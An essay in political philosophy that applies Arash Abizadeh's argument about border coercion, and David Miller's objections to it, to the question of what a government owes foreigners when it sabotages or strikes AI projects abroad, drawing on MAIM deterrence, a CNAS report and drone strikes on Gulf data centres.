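# Whether a state must justify its coercion to foreigners, from border control to disabling AI projects abroad

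## What is being asked when a government disables an AI project abroad?

When a government forces people to do or stop doing something, political philosophers generally expect it to justify itself to them. Most of the theory behind this concerns a state's own citizens, who live under its laws and, in a democracy, vote for the people who make them. But a state also exercises power over foreigners, who have no vote, at its borders and through its sanctions and armed forces. In 2008 the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that border control coerces foreigners, and that a democracy therefore owes them a justification and a say in its border rules. Philosophers have debated his claim since then, mostly in relation to migration.

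A similar question arises when a government has ways to stop an AI project in another country that it believes is too dangerous to go ahead. Disabling a foreign AI project means stopping AI development in another country without the developer's consent, by denial of supplies, sabotage, attack, threat or legal penalty. If a government does this, does it owe the people there reasons, a say in the decision, both, or neither?

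Coercion can take the form of an act or a threat. A coercive act intentionally removes an option a person would otherwise have had, typically by physical force. A coercive threat communicates an intention to harm someone if she does a certain thing, with the aim of deterring her. A guard who locks a woman in a room commits a coercive act. If he instead leaves the door open and promises to shoot her if she walks out, he makes a coercive threat. A person is subject to coercion when she is under such an act or threat, or under an authorisation to use force, such as a law that empowers the police to arrest her. This is true whether or not it changes what she does. The woman is subject to the guard's threat even if she had already planned to stay in the room.

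### Proposals to stop AI projects by threat or force

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch its nuclear weapons because the other would destroy it in return. In the AI version, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage might be anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre, one of the large buildings full of specialised chips in which developers train and run AI systems. The three thought such projects relatively easy to sabotage, and they held that this was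 already the position in which the AI superpowers found themselves. (Whether rivals could detect a dangerous project in time is a separate dispute.)

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defended two claims that readers of their proposal have tended to treat as one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), separates them. The first is a prediction that the United States will not develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) on its own, because rivals will threaten or sabotage the project. The second is advice that people of goodwill should try to get the United States and China to increase their AI capabilities slowly and together under the continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely path. The difference matters for justification because a prediction needs only evidence, while advice to keep up the threat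 is a recommendation to coerce, which raises the question of what the threatening state owes to the people under threat.

Game theory supplies a bleaker version of the prediction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by turning on the other whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. With the United States and China as the players, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The model assumes that both governments pursue their own advantage, so it does not establish whether either has a right to sabotage the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the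 AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress. A state that could have made itself resilient will find it harder to justify stopping a rival on the grounds that it had no choice.

By December 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, policy proposals ranged from a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to military preemption that would ensure nobody could build it. AGI usually means AI systems that can match people across a wide variety of tasks. The military option drew far more attention in late August 2026, when CNAS published a report by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration.

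### What Stokes recommended, and what the headlines claimed

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes asks how the United States and China would behave if AGI were imminent or already existed. He does not forecast whether or when it will arrive. He argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, and that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley, at least not yet.

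Stokes lists options for a state that has fallen behind, which he calls the "laggard state". One is to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option is to attack with missiles and bombs, which Stokes calls the most dangerous option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation.

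Stokes makes nine separate recommendations, and bombing is not among them. The closest is that the United States should run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to make sure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development, to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants the United States to offer AGI alternatives that avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' sovereign choices, which is in slight tension with an exercise in how to override such a choice.

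The coverage left out much of this. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that instruction to Stokes. The article reports him as saying that the United States "should" sabotage Chinese systems, while Wilkins introduces the same quoted words with "could". It also credits Stokes with the view that AGI is inevitable. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It is an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and does not represent the OECD's official views. The headline of Wilkins's article uses "consider", which is more accurate.

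Still, Stokes did include strikes, even preventive ones, among the measures whose feasibility he wanted the government to examine. At an online event after publication, he said that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. I think he was asking Washington to prepare for a decision about force, not to use it. But the wording of the exercise, "when and how", leaves little room for "whether", and none of the nine recommendations concerns what the United States would owe to the people whose work it stopped.

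### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already come under military attack, though for another reason. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. Amazon said that a drone had landed near the Bahrain site (Fortune, 2026), while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region there. The Uptime Institute, which Tom's Hardware cites, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

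This was an act of war, not an attempt to stop AI development. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the drones were part of a barrage Iran fired at the Emirates, Bahrain and other Gulf states the day after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader. According to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026), Iran's state media gave Amazon's support for the American military as the reason for the attack in Bahrain. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf, and then threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, an AI infrastructure programme. Help Net Security reports that Iran did not carry out that threat.

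The episode does show how far the harm can spread. The outages hit banking and payments (Kahn 2026), so people with no part in the war lost services they relied on. A strike on a data centre to stop an AI project could do the same. As of early September 2026, the OECD had recorded no actual incident of the kind Stokes discussed.

### An invented case

A made-up case is easier to think about, because real cases involve a war or a rivalry between nuclear powers, and it is hard to tell which feature is influencing one's judgement.

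Country A is a democracy of 300 million people. At its last election 150 million of them voted, and 80 million voted for the winner. In country B a private laboratory with 2,000 staff is training a very capable AI system. It rents its computing power from a data centre in a third country, C, and it has 50 million customers in many countries. The new government of A believes that the system will be dangerous and wants the work to stop. It has five means available:

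- It can refuse to sell the laboratory chips.
- It can sabotage the project in secret.
- It can strike the data centre in C.
- It can threaten publicly to do harm unless the work stops.
- It can pass a law with penalties for anyone, anywhere, who trains a system above a certain limit.

These means affect different people. A strike hits C, whose government may have no view about the laboratory. The law applies even to a student in some other country. What A owes people probably depends on which means it chooses and whom that affects.

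### Four questions about one act

Whether the act is permissible depends on what it does to people and what it prevents: how many would die in the strike, how dangerous the system is, and whether something milder would work. Much of the public argument about Stokes's report has been about this question. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". That objection applies whether or not Washington consults anybody first.

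Justice is about whether people get what they are due, and a permissible act can still result in injustice. Suppose the system in B would have killed a great many people, so A was right to stop it. Suppose also that A lets its own laboratories train systems above the same limit and does not compensate the customers who lost a service they had paid for. One can approve of stopping the system and still think A distributed the burdens unfairly.

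Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over people, which is separate from whether that power is used justly or wisely. A court that convicts an innocent man of theft after a fair trial has done him an injustice, but it had the right to try him. A vigilante who beats up the real thief has no such right, even if the thief deserves it. Now imagine that a rich citizen of A sabotages the laboratory in B on his own initiative, with the same evidence and the same result as if the government had done it. Most of us would want to know who gave him the authority. We can ask the same of A's government, because it does not govern B. TechRadar raises a version of this worry when it asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres if the United States may bomb Chinese ones out of distrust.

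Another question is to whom A owes a justification, and what it owes them. Its ministers will no doubt explain themselves to their own parliament. It is less clear whether they also owe an explanation to B's government, the 2,000 staff, people who live beside the data centre in C or the 50 million customers. A might owe them reasons, which would mean publishing its evidence and defending its decision in terms that people in B could accept. Or it might owe them a say, which would mean letting them take part before it decides. A could give either without the other. An engineer in B might accept A's reasons without having had a vote, or she might have a vote, lose heavily, and never hear a reason that she could accept.

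It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A government that says "The system was dangerous" is addressing permissibility. If it says "We won the election", it is addressing legitimacy, and that is a good answer as far as the people of A are concerned. Neither reply settles whether the engineer had a claim to a hearing.

### Who has a say

Political theorists call the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the demos. Two competing principles define who belongs to it. Under the all-affected principle, the demos includes everyone whose interests the decision affects. Under the all-subjected principle, it includes everyone subject to the state's power or law, though defenders of this principle disagree about what "subject" means.

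The two principles include different people in the hypothetical case. The all-affected principle includes the laboratory's 50 million customers, who lose something if it closes. It also includes the laboratory's competitors and, if the danger is as great as A believes, nearly everyone alive. The all-subjected principle is narrower. It is doubtful that A has exercised power over a customer who only loses a subscription, but an engineer who faces prison under A's law has a much stronger claim to be included.

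A's government will point to its electoral mandate from its own voters. It won the votes of 53 per cent of those who took part, or about 27 per cent of the population. Supporters of democracy do not usually think that this leaves the other 220 million people in A free to ignore the government. Seventy million of them voted and lost, and they can try again next time. Many of the rest could have voted but stayed at home. The laboratory's staff in B, unless some of them hold A's citizenship, had no vote and will have none at the next election.

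## How does Abizadeh argue that foreigners are owed a say over borders?

A would-be migrant has roughly the same relationship to the country she hopes to enter as the laboratory's staff in B have to the government of A. The country's voters choose the people who write the entry rules, and its guards enforce those rules against her, but she has no vote. Few people see anything undemocratic in this. On the "state sovereignty view", a state may set its entry policy as it likes and owes a justification for it only to its own members. Abizadeh (2008) argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* that nobody who believes in democracy at home can consistently hold that view.

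Abizadeh thought that the democratic commitment to self-government itself gives foreigners a claim to a say over borders. Many philosophers at the time thought that liberalism and democracy supported opposite conclusions about borders. Liberalism calls for the impartial treatment of all human beings, and writers such as Joseph Carens had used it to argue against closed borders. Their opponents often replied in the name of democracy, which Abizadeh thought they misunderstood. They argued that a people governs itself only if it controls the matters that affect its common life, including who joins it. Michael Walzer wrote that admission and exclusion "suggest the deepest meaning of self-determination".

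Abizadeh addresses his argument to people who already believe in democracy, specifically the kind in which people take part as equals. He asks what else that belief commits them to, and does not defend the belief itself. Someone who prefers rule by experts can reject that belief and ignore the rest of the argument. But a committed democrat already accepts it, so she cannot dismiss the conclusion as a moral constraint imposed on democracy from outside.

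Abizadeh's 2008 article is about who should have the authority to decide when people disagree about borders, and it does not argue for open borders. In *Closed Borders, Human Rights, and Democratic Legitimation*, Abizadeh (2010) holds that human rights require borders considerably more open than is now normal, but that someone must still have the authority to decide when people disagree about what those rights demand. The 2008 argument also leaves room for borders to exist. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have a border, but people cross it freely and the two provinces settle the rules jointly through Canada's federal institutions.

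### The argument in outline

Abizadeh calls his argument "surprisingly simple". It has two premises:

1. A state that exercises political power coercively must justify this democratically to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
2. By controlling its borders, a state exercises coercive power over non-members as well as members.

Abizadeh concludes that a state must justify its border controls democratically to both citizens and foreigners. This holds whether the country is rich or poor. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James disputes every step of the argument and points out that it counts as much against Bangladesh's coercion of Britons as against Britain's coercion of Bangladeshis.

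Abizadeh's argument applies to people a state coerces, and being affected by its policies is not enough. Suppose a rich country subsidises its cotton and ruins a farmer abroad. The all-affected principle gives the farmer a claim to be heard, but Abizadeh's premises do not, because nobody has used or threatened force against him. Abizadeh does not reject the all-affected principle. He leaves it out, though it would make his case easier, because he wants to reach his conclusion from a narrower starting point.

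### From autonomy to a say

Support for the first premise comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and his account of autonomy, a person's control over her own life. Raz thought that an autonomous life has three conditions:

- the mental capacities to form projects and pursue them
- an adequate range of valuable options
- independence, which means not being under another person's will through coercion or manipulation

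Abizadeh argues that coercion sometimes damages a person's mental capacities, as torture can. It always removes some option, but autonomy does not require every option, so the loss undermines autonomy only if too few good options remain. For example, a man whom the police keep out of one park still has plenty of other places to walk.

By contrast, coercion always invades independence on this account, because it subjects one person to another's will, however many options she has left. For example, a slave whose master leaves him an adequate range of choices still lives under his master's will, and his autonomy suffers for it. The source of the constraint also matters. A landslide and an armed gang can both close a mountain road, but only the gang subjects the traveller to its will.

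This leads to what Abizadeh, following the philosopher Michael Blake, calls the autonomy principle. A state must either give up a coercive practice or justify it in a way that is consistent with the autonomy of the people subject to it. Plenty of coercion can pass this test. People may need coercive institutions such as courts and police to live autonomous lives, and a state can then defend those institutions by showing that they add more to people's autonomy than they take away. But the people coerced must be the ones who benefit, which a state can show more easily to its residents than to the people it keeps out.

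Liberals and democrats disagree about what justification involves. Liberals, as Abizadeh describes them, want hypothetical justification, meaning reasons that everyone concerned could accept, whether or not anyone asks them. Democrats want democratic justification, through a process in which the people subject to power can actually take part as free equals. If an enlightened autocrat made laws so fair that no reasonable subject could object, her laws would pass the liberal test but lack democratic legitimacy, because her subjects had no part in making them.

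The requirement that people take part as free equals rules out a system in which a permanent majority imposes its laws on a permanent minority without giving reasons. Abizadeh has public deliberation in mind, though he leaves open whether people must deliberate in person or may do so through representatives. A vote alone is therefore not enough to give someone a "say" in his sense, and it might not be necessary.

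Abizadeh mentions two possible reasons why autonomy would require an actual say, and does not choose between them. Democratic institutions may be the only effective protection people have against coercion by their government. Alternatively, coercion may be compatible with a person's autonomy only if she can see herself as an author of the laws she lives under. He offers little defence of either reason. This is arguably the weakest part of the argument, since one could agree that coercion always requires good reasons and still deny that it requires giving people a say.

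As a fallback, Abizadeh (2010) points out in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* that a democrat can reach his conclusion without sharing his views on autonomy. She need only believe, for whatever reason, that people subject to a state's laws must have a right to take part in making them.

Abizadeh also has to explain what having a say achieves. Suppose a citizen votes against a law, loses, and then faces prison if she breaks it. If coercion always invades independence, the state has invaded hers just as it invades a foreigner's. In his 2010 reply Abizadeh amended the claim to say that coercion only "presumptively" invades autonomy, which leaves open that a democratic justification to the people under a law can overcome the invasion. He notes that Raz wavered too. Raz wrote that "all coercive interventions invade autonomy", but also that in a liberal state with adequate political rights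 they do not express an insult to anyone's autonomy. The amendment helps because it distinguishes the outvoted citizen, who has been given a democratic justification, from the foreigner, who has not.

### A people cannot vote on who the people are

Abizadeh argues that the demos, the people to whom a government must answer, is in principle unbounded. He rejects as incoherent the opposing view that "the people" means the citizens, so that every demos has a boundary and democracy applies only inside it.

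Part of his case is what the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the boundary problem. Suppose an island's inhabitants disagree about whether they are one people or two, a northern and a southern. They could hold a vote, but they would first have to decide whether to count the whole island together or the north separately, and the result might depend on that choice. Voting on how to count would raise the same problem. Whelan concluded that democracy presupposes a group that it cannot define. Anyone who believes in a bounded demos must therefore hold both that only the will of the people makes political decisions legitimate and that the decision about who belongs is legitimate even though no people's will produced it.

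The other part is the externality problem. Whoever draws a boundary around a people exercises power over everyone outside it. At a modern border that power can be terrifying, and Abizadeh mentions police dogs, electric wires, deportation and shooting on sight. Yet a bounded democracy claims it may ignore outsiders' views. If democracy requires a state to justify its power to everyone subject to that power, no state can meet the requirement when it draws a border, because drawing it denies outsiders any standing to receive a justification.

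Abizadeh blames both problems on a picture of the people as a body that exists before politics, with a will from which governments draw their authority. Without that picture, legitimacy depends on whether the people under a power can justify it to one another, and this idea excludes no one in advance. *On the Demos and its Kin* (Abizadeh 2012) keeps this claim and adds that the older picture has a worse result, a reliance on ethnicity. A theory that requires a people to exist before politics must explain what distinguishes that people from others. It appeals first to a shared culture, but culture cannot fix a boundary before politics either, so the theory falls back on ethnicity.

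Abizadeh uses "unbounded" to mean that a state cannot avoid having to justify its coercion democratically to someone simply by declining to make her a member. He still accepts that there is no global people with its own institutions and an awareness of itself, and that separate political units may be legitimate. He compares excluding foreigners to denying women the vote. Critics of an all-male electorate could appeal to democracy's own standards, because the state was coercing women without letting them take part in justifying that coercion. Replying that women did not belong to the electorate would not have answered the criticism.

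The externality problem arises for Abizadeh's opponents only if they already accept that a democracy must justify itself to everyone over whom it exercises power. A defender of the bounded demos can reject that principle, but then needs another explanation of why it was undemocratic to exclude women, perhaps that they lived permanently under the state's laws. The boundary problem is harder to avoid, but it shows only that a vote cannot settle who the people are. Something else might, such as what a democracy needs in order to work, and some replies to Abizadeh defend a bounded demos this way.

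### People who never wanted to come

Abizadeh argues that border control subjects people to coercion even if they have never been near the border, and not only in the more obvious case of a woman whom guards push back from a fence. A state actually coerces someone when its force or threats help to stop her from doing something she would otherwise probably have done. But a person can be subject to coercion without this, as when guards would stop her from leaving a room but she had already planned to stay. Similarly, a peaceful woman who would never kill anyone is subject to the law against murder, and in his view that is enough for the state to owe her a justification.

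An appendix sets out when a threat subjects someone to coercion. Call the person who makes the threat P and the person who receives it Q. A is the action that P wants to deter, and X is the harm he threatens. Four conditions must hold:

1. P tells Q that he intends to bring about X if she does A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X is worse for her than avoiding both, so that X gives her a reason not to do A.
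3. P makes the threat because he believes that X gives her such a reason.
4. Q believes that P is able to bring about X and intends to do so if she does A.

For the threat actually to coerce her, two more must hold:

5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of her reason for not doing A is to avoid X.

Conditions 1 to 4 are not enough to make a threat coercive. A man who tells his brother that he will stop lending him money if he gambles again may well meet all four, but few of us would call that coercion. Abizadeh therefore adds two more conditions. Condition N is that the threat invades Q's autonomy, and condition S is that X involves physical force against Q. A threat that meets all six conditions is certainly coercive. Force matters because someone who threatens it is threatening to use Q's body for purposes that are not Q's own.

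Abizadeh's original wording was nearly circular. He treated the invasion of autonomy as part of what makes a threat coercive, then used the claim that threats of force are coercive to infer that they invade autonomy. In 2010 he admitted that the wording was misleading. Conditions 1 to 4 are necessary for a coercive threat, and anyone who adds S has to show separately that a threat of force invades autonomy. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about the use of Q's body. Miller attacks it near this point in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, where he argues that border controls merely prevent people from doing something and that prevention need not undermine autonomy.

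Abizadeh sorts people outside the United States into four groups, using Mexicans and Zambians as his examples. He holds that all of them are subject to coercion.

| Group | Conditions met | Does the United States actually coerce them? |
|---|---|---|
| American agents stop them at the border by force | None needed, because this is a coercive act | Yes, by force |
| They stay away because they fear the penalties | 1 to 6 | Yes, by threat |
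| They cross illegally | 1 to 4 | No |
| They never wanted to enter | 1 to 5 | No |

The last group is the controversial one. A Zambian who doesn't want to visit America stays at home, as condition 5 requires, but not because of any threat. Abizadeh includes her for the same reason he includes the peaceful woman who is subject to the law against murder.

Many people have never heard of American immigration law. A farmer who knows nothing about the American border is not under a threat from it, because condition 1 requires P to tell Q something and condition 4 requires Q to believe it. But he may still be subject to an authorisation to use force, which, as Abizadeh points out in his 2010 reply, does not depend on communication. If a state secretly orders its agents to use force against someone, it subjects him to coercion just as a published law would. The farmer is therefore subject to American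 border control, because armed officials stand ready to stop him if he ever tries to enter.

This seems a better basis than the threat for the claim that border control coerces every foreigner. But it relies on a very broad idea of coercion, and rival accounts of who is subject to a state's power would not include the farmer.

### The Nigerian law and the Helms-Burton Act

Nigeria makes homosexuality a crime, so an American man would face punishment if he went there and had sex with a man. One reader asked Abizadeh whether Nigeria therefore subjects this American to coercion even while he is at home and has no interest in going. If it does, everyone is subject to the criminal law of every country, and Abizadeh's argument would seem to give everyone a say in all of it.

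Abizadeh answers that Nigeria's ban on gay sex does not coerce an American at home, because Nigeria has not threatened to punish him for having gay sex in America. The threat applies to him only if one combines two actions, entering Nigeria and having sex there, which fall under separate laws. A border law concerns only entry, and it applies to outsiders from the start. It is prior to a country's other laws in the sense that it normally helps to settle who comes under them.

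Some laws besides border laws also apply to people abroad. Abizadeh cites a 1993 Belgian law that let Belgian courts try atrocities that took place outside Belgium and did not involve Belgians. He also cites the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, an American law that he describes as threatening foreign companies that trade with Cuba. He thinks such laws are rare, and that a state must justify them to outsiders just as it must justify its border laws.

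The Helms-Burton Act fits his account less neatly than he suggests, because it does not penalise all trade with Cuba. Under Title III, as set out in Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Revives Trafficking Claims In First-Ever Helms-Burton Decision* (2026), "any person" who "traffics" in property that the Cuban government has confiscated since 1959 is liable to the American who owns the claim to it. Trafficking includes knowingly using the property or doing business that benefits from it. Congress meant to deter people, as condition 3 requires, since its findings in the U.S. Code give deterrence as a reason for allowing the lawsuits. Congress also found that international law lets a nation make rules for conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, but that finding concerns jurisdiction and does not settle whether the foreigners concerned should have a say.

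In 2008, when the article appeared, foreign companies had little reason to expect a lawsuit under Title III. According to AP's *Supreme Court sides with US company in claims over property seized* (2026), every president before Donald Trump suspended the right to sue, partly because American allies doing business in Cuba objected. A suspended threat probably does not meet condition 4. Trump allowed lawsuits in 2019. Havana Docks, an American company that once operated docks in Havana, sued four cruise lines that had brought tourists there, and a judge awarded it more than $400 million. An appeals court reversed the judgment, but in May 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to revive the claims. The cruise lines can still make other arguments, but companies that use confiscated property now have much more reason to worry about being sued.

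They would, however, face a lawsuit rather than physical force. The U.S. Code's *Liability for trafficking in confiscated property claimed by United States nationals* describes the sanction as a "civil remedy", so the Act does not plainly meet condition S. Abizadeh does not discuss this, but he could reply that courts ultimately enforce their judgments by force. He could also rely on two other tests he sketches in a note, under which a threat is coercive if carrying it out would leave someone without an adequate range of options or remove an option fundamental to her life plans. Those tests suit a person better than a cruise company. Another part of the Act, listed in the contents printed with the U.S. Code's *Findings*, bars foreigners who traffic in confiscated property from entering the United States. That sanction is itself a border control, so on his account it does involve force.

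### Do the reasons for having borders support unilateral control?

Defenders of unilateral control can still appeal to self-determination. Citizens may fear that if anyone can come, they will lose the generous welfare state they have built or the culture they want to protect. Abizadeh objects that this argument takes for granted which people is entitled to govern itself. But he accepts that there can be good reasons for dividing the world into separate political units, so he asks whether any of the five he finds most plausible would also support a unilateral right to close the border.

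One argument for border control is that borders protect a diversity of ways of life, which gives people more options. Abizadeh replies that a person who would like to live in a more egalitarian country gains no option if that country will not let her in. He also doubts that open borders destroy diversity, since few people expect them to erase the differences between the French and the Germans. Another argument is that a world of many states guards against global tyranny. But part of that protection comes from people being able to flee a tyrant, which requires other countries to let them in.

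Borders may also let people share a state with those they want to live with. Abizadeh imagines a world of two states and five groups of equal size. Groups A and B want to live together without the others, and so do D and E. C wants to join D and E. If D and E may shut C out, C has to live with A and B, and only D and E get what they want. If C joins D and E, then A, B and C get what they want. Outsiders have preferences about borders too, so a rule that counts only insiders' preferences can satisfy fewer people than one that counts both. He thinks this favours giving insiders some control over a border that stays partly open.

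Abizadeh reaches much the same conclusion about the argument that smaller political units give each person more influence over her life. Control over entry gives people influence over whom they share a country with, and would-be migrants want that influence too.

Abizadeh thinks that only the protection of minorities would justify some unilateral control over borders, and only in limited circumstances. A group that others would always outvote in a larger state may need a state of its own. If newcomers could then outnumber and dominate the group, its state may need to be able to close the border on its own.

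These arguments count more clearly against closed borders than for giving foreigners a say. A country could admit everyone who flees a tyrant without letting any of them help write its entry rules. Abizadeh answers a similar objection in a note, saying that foreigners should not have to depend on "the goodness of citizens' hearts". That gives democrats a reason to want foreigners to participate, but it comes from the first premise, not from the reasons for having borders.

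### How much say, and in what form?

Citizens may seem to have more at stake in border policy than foreigners do, and so to deserve more influence over it. Abizadeh thinks that this is false of some foreigners, such as the Africans who risk their lives in the waters between Morocco and Spain. But he accepts that stakes differ, and he uses Raz's conditions to allow for it. Border control invades the independence of everyone subject to it, so everyone should have some say. How much depends on what entry would add to a person's options:

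- Foreigners for whom entry has little value would have the weakest rights of participation.
- Those for whom it is a valuable option would have stronger rights.
- Those who need it to have an adequate range of options at all would have stronger rights still.
- Citizens would perhaps have the strongest.

Abizadeh distinguishes this from the all-affected principle. He argues that a person has a say only if she is subject to coercion, and that her stakes then determine how much say she has.

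It is harder to see who would do the grading. Abizadeh says that nobody can legitimately decide how valuable an option is to people without their participation, but this leaves open how much weight each person should have in that decision. The boundary problem seems to return here, now about shares of influence rather than membership. He says that a precise answer would need a theory of political equality, which he does not offer.

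Abizadeh thinks a border regime could become democratically legitimate in two ways. Citizens and foreigners could control it jointly, or institutions in which everyone takes part could delegate control to individual states, for reasons addressed to all. The United Nations' present rules already leave border control to each state, but Abizadeh does not count this as delegation because it does not meet his conditions of participation, freedom and equality. The institutions he has in mind range from a global federation to joint bodies between countries with close ties, such as the United States and Mexico. A state could also give some foreigners rights to take part in its domestic process. He does not want the world's population to settle border policy by simple majority vote.

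Almost no institutions give foreigners a say over borders, apart from limited arrangements such as those within the European Union. Abizadeh concludes that today's unilateral border regimes are democratically illegitimate. He offers the unbounded demos as a standard for criticising them, not as a plan for replacing them. He thinks the best institutions depend on historical circumstances and would have to be found by trial and error. His only firm demand for the present is that foreigners get a greater say.

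Abizadeh concedes in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion* that border coercion may sometimes be legitimate before such institutions exist, even though it is not democratically legitimate. A state in that position has a continuing duty to help make democratic justification possible.

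## Is stopping people from doing something the same as coercing them?

Abizadeh's conclusion depends on both of his premises, and the political theorist David Miller attacked the second. He argues that border controls prevent would-be migrants from doing something but do not coerce them, and so give them no right to take part in deciding border policy. If Miller is right, a democrat can believe that a state must answer democratically to everyone it coerces and still leave that policy to its citizens.

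### Forcing and preventing

Nguyen (2014), in *The Debate of Immigration*, a thesis on the exchange, sets out two definitions of coercion from Miller's article. The first, which Miller attributes to Raz and Abizadeh, covers any threat of seriously bad consequences that stops someone from doing what she would otherwise have done. Miller thinks this is too broad, because such a threat may leave her with plenty of other things to do. He prefers the second, which he considers closer to ordinary usage. On this definition, one person coerces another when he forces her into some "relatively specific course of action" by threatening bad consequences if she does anything else.

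A mugger coerces in this second sense when he tells his victim to hand over her cash or be stabbed, because he leaves her no acceptable alternative to the act he has chosen. Someone who merely prevents an act rules out that act and leaves the others open. Miller accepts that the difference is partly one of degree, since prevention comes closer to coercion as it rules out more alternatives. For example, a guard who blocks nine of a building's ten exits more or less decides how everyone will leave.

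Miller also makes an exception, which Abizadeh records in a note to his 2010 reply. If prevention leaves a person without an adequate range of valuable options, it does coerce her, and the state then owes her a democratic justification. This could matter a great deal for refugees. Suppose a woman faces persecution at home and can reach only one other country. If that country turns her away, it coerces her even on Miller's view.

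Miller's exception is harder to apply when ten countries are within her reach and all of them turn her away. Each has closed only one of her ten options, but together they leave her with none. She has a claim under the exception if the refusals are considered together, but perhaps not if they are considered separately. Nearly every country controls its borders, so the choice between these two approaches matters a good deal.

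Miller thinks a state must justify preventing people from entering, because prevention restricts their freedom. But he holds that the person prevented "does not necessarily have a right to be included" in the institution that prevents her.

### The restaurant, the house and the island

Miller argues mainly from three examples. In the first, which Nguyen describes, Peter asks Jane to have dinner with him at a Thai restaurant, and Jane says she will come only if he picks one that isn't Thai. She has ruled out the evening he wanted, but he can still have dinner with her almost anywhere else, and nobody would say that he is now subject to her will. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), a blog post about the exchange, compares this to turning down a marriage proposal, which prevents the suitor from marrying the woman he asked but leaves him free to marry someone else.

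The second example is a neighbour who keeps trying to enter Miller's house uninvited. Miller keeps the door shut and warns that he will call the police. If the police drag the neighbour away, they coerce him. But Miller denies that he coerced the neighbour by refusing to let him in, because "Every other option but this one remained open to him."

Miller treats borders in the same way. He accepts that officials coerce migrants when they handcuff them or force them onto planes, but he thinks the exclusion itself is separate. To isolate it, he imagines a state surrounded by a physical barrier that nobody can cross without permission. A traveller who reaches the barrier is blocked, though no official has touched her.

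In the third example, a Scottish landowner threatens that anyone who sets foot on his remote island will be shot. His threat applies to everyone in the world, though almost no one has ever thought of going there. Miller calls this "hypothetical coercion", meaning that a person would face coercion if she decided to do a certain thing. He thinks that most such threats concern things we would never consider doing, and so have "no bearing on our autonomy". He is arguing against Abizadeh's claim that the United States subjects a Zambian to coercion even if she has never wanted to go there.

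Miller's view seems to imply that if two states have identical border rules and people want to enter only one of them, only that state could be coercing foreigners. Nguyen finds this strange, but it may not be so odd. A ban on whaling puts pressure on whalers and makes no difference to people in a landlocked village, even though the law is the same for both.

A more serious problem is that the three examples differ in ways that could matter. Jane threatens no force, and she is entitled to withhold her company. The householder relies on force, but only to protect his own home. The landowner threatens to kill people for trespassing. One could agree with Miller about Jane and still think the landowner is coercing people.

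### Laws that authorise force

Abizadeh begins his reply with two sections of Canada's Criminal Code. Section 235 threatens murderers with life in prison, while section 25 authorises officers to use as much force as they need to enforce the law. Officials who act on an authorisation watch people and stand ready to use force on them. Abizadeh calls this "invigilation", a word he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit.

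Abizadeh counts secret orders to use force as coercion, just as he does published laws. Such orders are a hard case for Miller. Suppose a government secretly orders its agents to seize a particular journalist if she tries to leave the country. It has not threatened her, because it has told her nothing, but she can no longer leave.

Both definitions that Nguyen reports from Miller require one person to communicate something to another, so they don't cover the journalist, at least until the agents seize her. Miller could call her situation hypothetical coercion, since nothing happens to her unless she goes to the airport, but that seems a poor description of someone whom armed officials are waiting to arrest. Nor does it help her that she could avoid them by staying at home, because she doesn't know that she needs to.

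### Hayek's mistake, and Miller's

According to Abizadeh, the idea that people are not coerced by what they can avoid goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that a law does not coerce people if it is general, applies to everyone impartially, carries known penalties and is possible to avoid breaking. In his view, taxes are coercive because people have to pay them, but the law against murder is not, because anyone can avoid the penalty by not killing people.

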